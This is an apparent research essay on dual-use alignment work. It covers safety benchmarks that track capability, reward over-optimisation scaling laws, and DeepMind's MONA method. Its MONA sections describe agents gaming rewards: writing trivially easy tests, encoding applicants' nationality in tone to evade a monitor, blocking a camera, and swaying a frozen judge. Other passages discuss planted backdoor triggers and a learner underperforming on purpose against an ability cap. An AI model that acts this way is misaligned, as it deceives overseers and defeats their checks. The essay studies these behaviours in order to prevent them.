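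One commenter on the post asks why only open-ended RL should teach a model to plan ahead or surpass human ability, when RLHF is also reinforcement learning. The post's author replies that planning helps solve complex problems but doesn't help produce text a user will like. This is reasonable for a short chat, but less so for an agent that spends a month on a project before a client judges the result, because the client will prefer the work of an agent that planned well.

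Another commenter points out that models such as o1 earn reward for answering questions correctly, not for accomplishing things in the world. The author agrees that this matters, and considers RL on real-world tasks far more dangerous than RL on difficult mathematics, and RL on difficult mathematics more dangerous than plain language modelling. The author also predicted that RL on real-world tasks would soon be common, which was a good prediction, since agents in training now routinely get a working computer.

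The underlying trouble is that who or what gives the reward doesn't determine what the reward is for. People can approve of competence, and programs can check conduct:

| | Reward for good conduct | Reward for competence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person judges** | A reviewer prefers the report that admits a mistake | A lawyer prefers the contract with fewer loopholes |
| **A program checks** | A script confirms that the agent left forbidden files alone | A script confirms that the agent's code passes its tests |

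Comparing the columns is more useful than comparing the rows. A developer who cared only about capability would want to keep the rewards in the right column and have little interest in those in the left. But many real rewards belong in both columns. For example, when a person compares two answers, their single verdict usually favors the one that is both more honest and more useful.

Approval also isn't the same as good values, since a model can win it by flattery.

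### Testing the line with numbers

Researchers can measure whether safety scores simply rise with capability, rather than argue about definitions. *Safetywashing* did this in 2024. The title means passing off capability improvements as safety improvements.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it became its capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

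$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and several well-known safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least that strongly. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

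| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Using the facts in a passage to answer a question about social groups | 76.8% |
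| BBQ, ambiguous | Not falling back on stereotypes when the passage doesn't give the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Here, capability correlated with knowing what is right but not with doing it. *Safetywashing* suggests this distinction but warns against relying on it without measuring, since another test of behaviour might correlate closely with capability.

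The formula used to measure calibration can affect whether the result also reflects capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong (lower is better). If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the score also depends on accuracy. Among chat models, calibration as measured by the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

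These figures describe models that are long out of date. They also can't show what a particular safety method does. If developers put the most safety work into their best models, safety and capability will rise together even if neither causes the other. A method could also improve the score on a benchmark that doesn't track capability while making the model more capable in some other way. Measuring a method's effect requires comparing the same model with and without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

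In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing agree with one another, and whether they agree more than benchmarks that claim to measure different things. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks often agreed about as well across labels as within them, so a test of "reasoning" and a test of "knowledge" may measure much the same thing.

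This complicates judging research by its ratio of safety to capability. Capability behaves roughly like a single quantity that many benchmarks can measure, but safety doesn't, so a method's ratio may depend largely on which safety benchmark its inventors chose.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, which is supposed to measure bias, tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it does other bias benchmarks. That agrees with the 2024 result for the disambiguated questions. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

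*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that estimates ability from which questions each model gets right. A single safety ability explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusal (the correlation was 0.89). But they tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer can apparently raise a model's refusal scores without adding any capability by making it refuse more of everything, but this isn't what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

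Such results can also depend heavily on the metric and on the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main metric is the F1 score, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

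$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69$$

That is better than 5 of the 21 real models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a measure of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, down from 0.85 when only the first nine models were included. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark also vanished when Wang and colleagues went from 7 models to 18, with the correlation changing from −0.64 to 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven models would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. It is now good practice to publish a new safety benchmark with its capability correlation, but researchers should test many more than seven models to calculate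 it.

They found that among 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge of science and other subjects did better at customer service tasks (correlation 0.60). Among 21 models from the same years, the more knowledgeable ones did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). This contrast is worth testing on newer models. If it holds up, it is evidence that the more worrying kinds of misbehaviour don't go away as models improve, and that research on them is distinct from research on capability.

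### Methods that improve both at once

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, thinks it may be a mistake to keep alignment and capability apart. In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), it argues that researchers should look for methods that make AI both safer and more capable. Companies will build ever more capable AI whatever alignment researchers do, but if a safety method also improves performance, even a company that doesn't care about safety has to adopt it to keep up. The best imaginable method would eliminate the risk of human extinction and be so useful that nobody could compete without it.

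AE Studio surveyed over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than the survey found.

RLHF is the essay's main example, since every leading laboratory uses it. The essay also cites a 2022 result from Anthropic, in which training models to be helpful and harmless improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. If this pattern is general, small models may be misleading about how a safety method affects capabilities, which is a reason to test such methods on large ones.

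The essay's other examples are weaker. It treats OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability, and notes that o1 did about four times better on a difficult jailbreak test. But OpenAI hasn't published how it trained o1, and DeepSeek's R1 reached similar abilities without step-by-step rewards. The essay's most enthusiastic support is for giving AI the mechanisms behind human empathy, so that an agent takes other agents' interests into account. This idea is speculative, and an AI that understood people better without caring about them would be more dangerous.

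A commenter objects that if the people who rate answers in RLHF rewarded helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, the model would probably be at least as capable. So the capability comes from one part of the method and much of the safety from another, and a company can drop the safety part. AE Studio replies that some methods can improve either safety or capability, depending on how people use them, while others inherently improve both, and it puts RLHF in the second group. I think the commenter is right about RLHF, because developers can choose what the raters reward.

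Another commenter distinguishes two senses of "alignment tax." The first is how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of the AI it is applied to. The second is how much harder it is to build safe advanced AI than dangerous advanced AI. Alignment work that makes AI more useful has a negative tax in the first sense, but safe AI can still be harder to build.

Suppose safe AI needs 10 more units of research and dangerous AI needs 6. A method that supplies one unit needed by both leaves 9 and 5. The gap is still 4 units, but safe AI now needs 1.8 times as much work as dangerous AI, up from about 1.7. By Gooen and Shovelain's rule, the method has made things slightly worse, even though developers gave up nothing to use it and all of them adopted it. AE Studio accepts the distinction and says it wants methods powerful enough to move developers towards safe AI, not just any capability gain from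 alignment research.

According to another comment, a company with a million dollars to spend will compare a safety method with other ways to improve its model. If the safety method adds 2 points to a benchmark and more ordinary training adds 5, a company that chooses safety gives up 3 points. AE Studio would say that some safety methods may be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. That is possible, but it has to be shown case by case.

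AE Studio's later essay *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* says evidence continues to emerge that alignment techniques can enhance capabilities. It compares them to the design of the F-16 fighter, whose emphasis on low weight struck military leaders as naive before it proved an advantage. The comparison supports the claim that a constraint can improve a design, but a better AI, like a better fighter, is an advantage to anyone who uses it.

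For a strategy that needs a new RL method, a negative alignment tax would make other developers more likely to keep the safety part. But if they drop it, the strategy could still bring dangerous AI closer. Researchers who claim their method has a negative tax could test this by removing the safety part and retraining the model. If the model is just as capable without it, competitors have no reason to keep it.

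## Training procedures that adapt to existing models

Strategies like Cannell's are dangerous largely because somebody has to build a new learner for them. A training procedure avoids this danger if it works with whatever learner already exists. Such a procedure is adaptable. It takes the learner as an argument, as a function in a program would, and needs only a fixed interface through which the learner produces outputs for a task, accepts a reward for each output, and updates itself from those rewards. The procedure doesn't depend on how the learner stores information or calculates the update.

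A minimal version looks like this:

```
def train(learner, tasks, reward, rounds):
    for i in range(rounds):
        task = pick_one(tasks)
        outputs = learner.respond(task, n=2)
        scores = [reward(task, output) for output in outputs]
        learner.update(task, outputs, scores)
    return learner
```

Suppose the task is to report on a job that went wrong, and the reward is 1 for admitting the mistake and 0 for hiding it. One possible learner is a table with an estimated reward for each option. Both estimates start at 0.5, and the learner usually picks the option with the higher estimate. Each time it tries an option, it moves that option's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward. After it tries each option once, the estimates are 0.55 for admitting and 0.45 for hiding, so it now usually admits mistakes.

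Another possible learner is a tiny network with one adjustable number, $\theta$. The network admits the mistake with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and starts at $\theta=-2$, or 12%. Its update compares each output's reward with the average of the two, and adds 0.5 to $\theta$ whenever one output admits the mistake and the other hides it. One such round raises the probability to 18%, and four raise it to 50%. The same code works for both learners, and would also run on a language model with billions of adjustable numbers.

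Some safety ideas need more than this interface. Byrnes's suggestion of computing the reward from a learner's thoughts requires a component that can read that particular learner. Safety probes, small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, have a similar problem. Developers can reuse the method for making a probe, but Wu and Wei (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that every new model requires retraining the probe.

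### Three ways to avoid pushing the frontier

Researchers can apply an adaptable procedure to an existing learner, as Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-3, so nobody has to invent a better learner for the sake of safety. But the training can still make the learner much more capable. DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero was also adaptable, and it made an existing model far better at mathematics.

Researchers can also develop the procedure on the weakest learner that shows the property they want to study. For example, they can use a small model that flatters its users to find out how to stop flattery. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Very small models may not be enough, however. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on safety, security and privacy, reports that safety scores levelled off at around 4 billion parameters, and suggests that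 smaller models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles. If that is right, the smallest suitable models are still far smaller than frontier models.

Finally, researchers can apply the procedure to a model only after somebody else has released one that is at least as capable. The safer version then lags behind the leading models. If a new leading model comes out every four months and adapting the procedure takes three, the safer version is up to date for one month in four. This approach also excludes models that never become public, such as the research prototype behind OpenAI's July incident. Only the developer can apply a safety procedure to those models, and the procedure has to be ready when the model is.

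### How far to trust a reward model

Working on weak learners is useful only if the results carry over to strong ones. The best evidence that some results do comes from research on reward over-optimisation, in which a learner's scores from a reward model keep rising while its answers get worse by the standard the reward model was meant to capture.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in the setting OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised learners against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

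They measured how far a learner had moved from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of how much its outputs differ from the original ones. With RL, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation improves the answers and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation worsens them. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the score peaks at 1.8 when $d\approx4.5$, and all the improvement is gone by $d\approx12.2$. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.1 and moves to $d\approx10.3$. In the experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward models got larger, while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

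Retraining the reward model on fresh data also helps. If developers do this $k$ times at equal intervals of $d$, the formula predicts an extra $\beta d\log k$, provided $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time. With $\beta=0.4$, four rounds would raise the score at $d\approx4.5$ from 1.8 to about 4.3. Gao and his co-authors made this prediction but didn't test it.

Gao and colleagues compared learners of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and it exploited the reward model by about the same amount. If this held in general, developers could use a small learner to work out how long it is safe to train a large one. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also expect that AI may one day be capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, which could make the formula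 break down, and they advise caution about extrapolating from it.

Later work has extended the result. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to go. In their mathematical model, the average gain can't exceed

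$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in quality. With 100,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the logarithm is 7.6, so allowing a divergence above 7.6 can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. A hundred times as much data would raise the ceiling by only 27%.

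Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula doesn't include the learner's size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to work on small learners, but they didn't test whether size matters, because all the answers came from a single model with 4 billion parameters.

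### Failures that change with size

Other experiments show failures that do depend on size. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that larger agents earned more of the reward their designers had written down and less of the reward the designers had intended. Sometimes the intended reward dropped suddenly at a particular size, so a test on a slightly smaller agent would not have revealed the problem. Giving an agent finer control over simulated traffic also lowered the intended reward, while the written reward stayed about the same.

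Language models can also become less safe as they get larger. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of prompts, compared with 14.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version. When asked how to exploit a teammate's guilt, the small model refused, while the large one gave a strong disclaimer and then explained how to do it step by step. A researcher trying to correct this behavior would have found almost no examples of it in the small model.

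But bigger models don't always behave worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak grader at similar rates. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking became rarer as models grew to 32 billion parameters, though the largest model still hacked 11.9% of the time with the better reward and clean data. The trend can also reverse between model generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model (1.94 against 1.71, where higher is worse), while in the 3.0 generation Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53).

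Size may not be the main difference between learners. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models from different companies in the same text games, which offered opportunities to cheat. In the two-player games, the rate of cheating depended mainly on the model and changed little with the description of the opponent. A procedure that works on one company's model therefore needs to be tested again on another's, even if the two are equally capable.

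Researchers also disagree about how much of the cheating comes from the learner and how much from the procedure. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of RL on verifiable rewards, one in which a model cheats in training because it already had the habit, and another in which training amplifies cheating. In the paper's experiments, cheats that worked on many prompts became more frequent than those that worked on few, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Training normally updates the same parameters for all prompts, so a cheat that earns reward on one becomes more likely on the others. This part of the problem comes from the procedure, which makes it more plausible that changing the procedure could help with many learners.

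### Moving fixes from small models to large ones

Some fixes do transfer between models. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave almost every time. They found a vector that switched off the trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then used a small network to translate the vector for a model three times as large and for a 3-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. In both, the trigger then worked less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, researchers moved vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

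Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that safety methods transfer reliably to frontier systems, which is a large extrapolation from models with 8 billion parameters. They would require every company that releases a frontier model to publish, within one to three months, a smaller version trained on the same data with 0.5 to 5% as many parameters (5 to 50 billion for a trillion-parameter model). The proposal is sensible even if the conclusion is wrong, because outsiders could develop a fix on the small version and the company could check it on the large one.

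Researchers can sometimes predict how well a method will work on a larger model before they have one. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labelled examples. Formulas fitted to a family's smallest models predicted the probe's error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. These predictions are accurate enough to help with planning but not to rely on, and extending them to a model that tries to evade its monitors would be a much larger extrapolation.

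This evidence suggests that a failure in a weak model is worth studying, but that finding none is weak evidence about a stronger model. It also suggests that a fix is more likely to carry over to a stronger model if it removes the learner's reason to misbehave than if it works only because a weak learner can't find a way around it.

### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a training procedure called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent does something early on that lets it collect undeserved reward later. This is hard to catch because each step can look harmless.

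An ordinary RL agent learns to choose the action that leads to the highest total reward from that point on. MONA changes what counts:

1. The agent takes one step.
2. An overseer rates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, before seeing what it leads to.
3. The update uses this approval, plus any reward the step earned immediately, and ignores all later reward.

In symbols, an ordinary agent picks its action $a$ in state $s$ to maximise the first expression below, and a MONA agent the second:

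$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{discounted later rewards}\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

In the researchers' programming test, an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Tests earned reward for being valid and correct, whether or not they were demanding. Suppose demanding and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the agent's code then earns 0.6 on the demanding tests and 1 on the trivial ones. An ordinary agent learns to write trivial tests because they bring a total reward of 1.9 instead of 1.5. A MONA agent's test-writing is reinforced only by the 0.9, which is the same either way, so it has no incentive to make the tests easier.

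In the experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write tests that were easy to pass. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but separate high-quality tests showed that it wrote worse code. Both agents received the same feedback, and MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to notice it.

In another test, the agent rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with suspicion for an English one, then used the tone to decide. The MONA agent didn't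 do this, and scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

The third test took place in a small grid world. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the round once it detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the public data, that the ordinary agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time.

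MONA can be adapted to different kinds of models. Farquhar and colleagues ran it on a language model, a lookup table and a small neural network trained with PPO. The argument for it also doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, since a more capable agent still gets no immediate reward for setting up a later hack. However, an agent could have learned to set up such hacks elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that RL provides, and that a model with its own goals might pursue multi-step hacks anyway.

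### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one. In these tests, much of the difference was reward for cheating. But MONA can also keep an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer would have approved. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. Their tests were designed to detect cheating, so they are a poor measure of how much useful work would be lost this way. The researchers don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could usually still detect and correct.

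The overseer must also base approval on a judgment of the step itself, not on its observed outcome. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and based approval on whether that decision was right. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned. An overseer can safely ask other people to predict whether a step will help, or commission a research project to do so, as long as the overseer understands why it would help. A prediction market may not provide that understanding, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict success without revealing the reason.

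Good foresight is expensive, so developers would probably want to train a model to supply it. Heath tried this in the grid world. His best agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have needed more training. Because the agent failed so often, the result is also weak evidence about whether learned approval prevents hacking.

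MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming test, an agent could still write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The agent can also flatter the overseer, because approval is rewarded immediately. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for somebody to judge. If an agent can do serious damage with one command, the steps might have to be very small, though nobody knows how small.

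### Capping speed and ability

MONA limits which plans an agent has reason to learn. Developers could also limit how capable the agent becomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a theoretical case for this. Unless an astronomical amount of information goes into specifying the reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe. If designers limit the agent's capabilities enough, though, even a reward with a short description can give better results than the status quo. The theorem shows that such a limit exists but does not provide a way to calculate it for any real system.

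A commenter on *Blog post review* (2022), a review of Cannell's sandbox proposal, suggests that developers deliberately limit the agents' abilities and how fast they learn, for a more practical reason. Cannell expects the sandbox to contain its agents partly because intelligence takes so much computing power. The commenter doesn't want to count on that, since a good enough AI programmer might fit far more intelligence into the same hardware.

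Limiting only how fast an agent learns delays changes in its behavior but doesn't prevent them. If the small network from the start of this section learned at a tenth of the rate, it would still come to admit its mistakes half the time, but after 40 rounds instead of 4. The delay can be useful if people check the agent between rounds. To limit how much the agent changes in total, developers also have to limit the number of rounds or the distance $d$ it may move from its starting point. Slower learning can also change what an agent learns. In *Wrong the Same Way*, whether cheating rose or fell during training depended on the size of the updates.

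A cap on ability takes one more line in the training loop, which stops the run when the learner passes a set score on a test of dangerous skills. The cap works only if the test measures those skills well, and a learner that knows about the cap might do badly on purpose. Cannell's agents would have no reason to do so, because they have never heard of AI.

But a capped agent provides less evidence about the uncapped one that developers would eventually want to sell. The reviewer gave less than a 1% chance that an agent would improve itself rapidly outside the sandbox after failing to do so inside it. Deliberate caps would make that much more likely, unless developers keep them in place after release. Caps are therefore better for learning how a procedure works than for certifying a design for the real world.

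### If it fits any model, it fits a stronger one

The main objection to adaptable procedures is that anybody with a stronger learner can use them and change the reward, since both are arguments in the training loop above. Researchers who carefully develop a procedure on a 4-billion-parameter model cannot control who runs it on a model 500 times as large. A procedure that depended on the quirks of one weak model would be much safer in this respect.

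A safety method does little good unless many developers use it. Suppose ten developers each train a powerful model, and each model without the safety method has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the method is so hard to adapt that only two developers use it, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of the other eight models causes a disaster. If the method is easy enough for eight developers to use, that chance falls to about 10%. This assumes that the method works perfectly and the risks are independent, but it shows why careful developers can't solve the problem by protecting only their own models.

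The calculation changes if the procedure also makes models more capable. If the two developers who leave out the safety part can use the rest to build models that each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is 36%, slightly higher than when hardly anybody used the method. So how easily a procedure spreads matters less than what developers can do with it after removing the safety part.

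MONA does well by this standard. If a competitor removes its short horizon and goes back to rewarding final outcomes, they are left with mostly ordinary RL, which everyone already has. The exception is the approval, because an efficient and reliable way to judge whether a step will turn out to be useful would also help ordinary RL. Research on learned approval therefore has more potential for misuse than the rest of the method. A new procedure for getting more skill out of verifiable rewards does badly, because a competitor would keep the skill.

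Developers had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF, but they have little reason to adopt MONA, which lowers measured performance to prevent failures nobody can see. It may need regulation or an agreement among developers to spread. Being easy to adapt would still help, because regulators can more easily require a method that works with every company's models.

### Publishing and withholding

Researchers who worry about misuse could keep a procedure secret, but in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner argues that secrecy has only "niche uses". If it would be bad for others to know about some research, he thinks researchers should mostly not do it in the first place. He accepts that secrecy can make sense when researchers discover something unexpected or change their minds about whether the work was a good idea. It can also make sense when an organisation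 is already ahead and does not want to help competitors reach something dangerous first, and it will make more sense for companies that are close to building superintelligent AI. Otherwise he thinks publishing is better, because secrets lose value quickly, while publishing brings researchers money and prestige for further work and lets other people build on the results.

Steiner expects more disagreement about this than about anything else in his essay, and names Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as organisations that have expected to gain from unpublished work. The history of reasoning models mostly supports him, since DeepSeek matched o1 within months without knowing OpenAI's training method. Keeping a safety method secret also prevents competitors from adopting it and outsiders from looking for its flaws.

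But a few months can matter, and an adaptable procedure is unusually easy to copy. The critic of Greenblatt and Stastny's plan to speed up safety-relevant skills warns that even vague details of a technique may be enough for others to reproduce it. The critic recommends that dual-use researchers invite others to look for flaws in their plans and, before they start, register a policy for handling dangerous results.

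Fixing the publication policy in advance makes sense because researchers judge their own results poorly once the work is done. By then they have spent a year on the project, a conference deadline is near, and several colleagues already know roughly how the method works. Before they start, they could agree to test the finished procedure with its safety part removed. If this version makes a model no more capable than ordinary training does, they would publish everything, including the code. Otherwise, someone with no stake in the paper would decide who may see the method, and the researchers would publish only the safety results and the tests others need to check them.

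The policy should also cover the case where the procedure improves both safety and capability. Withholding it leaves other developers' models without protection, but publishing it makes every model more capable, including those whose developers leave out the safety part. The researchers could share it first with safety teams at a few leading developers, who would have to promise to use the method only for safety. This would protect the most capable models sooner, though the researchers should expect to gain months rather than years.
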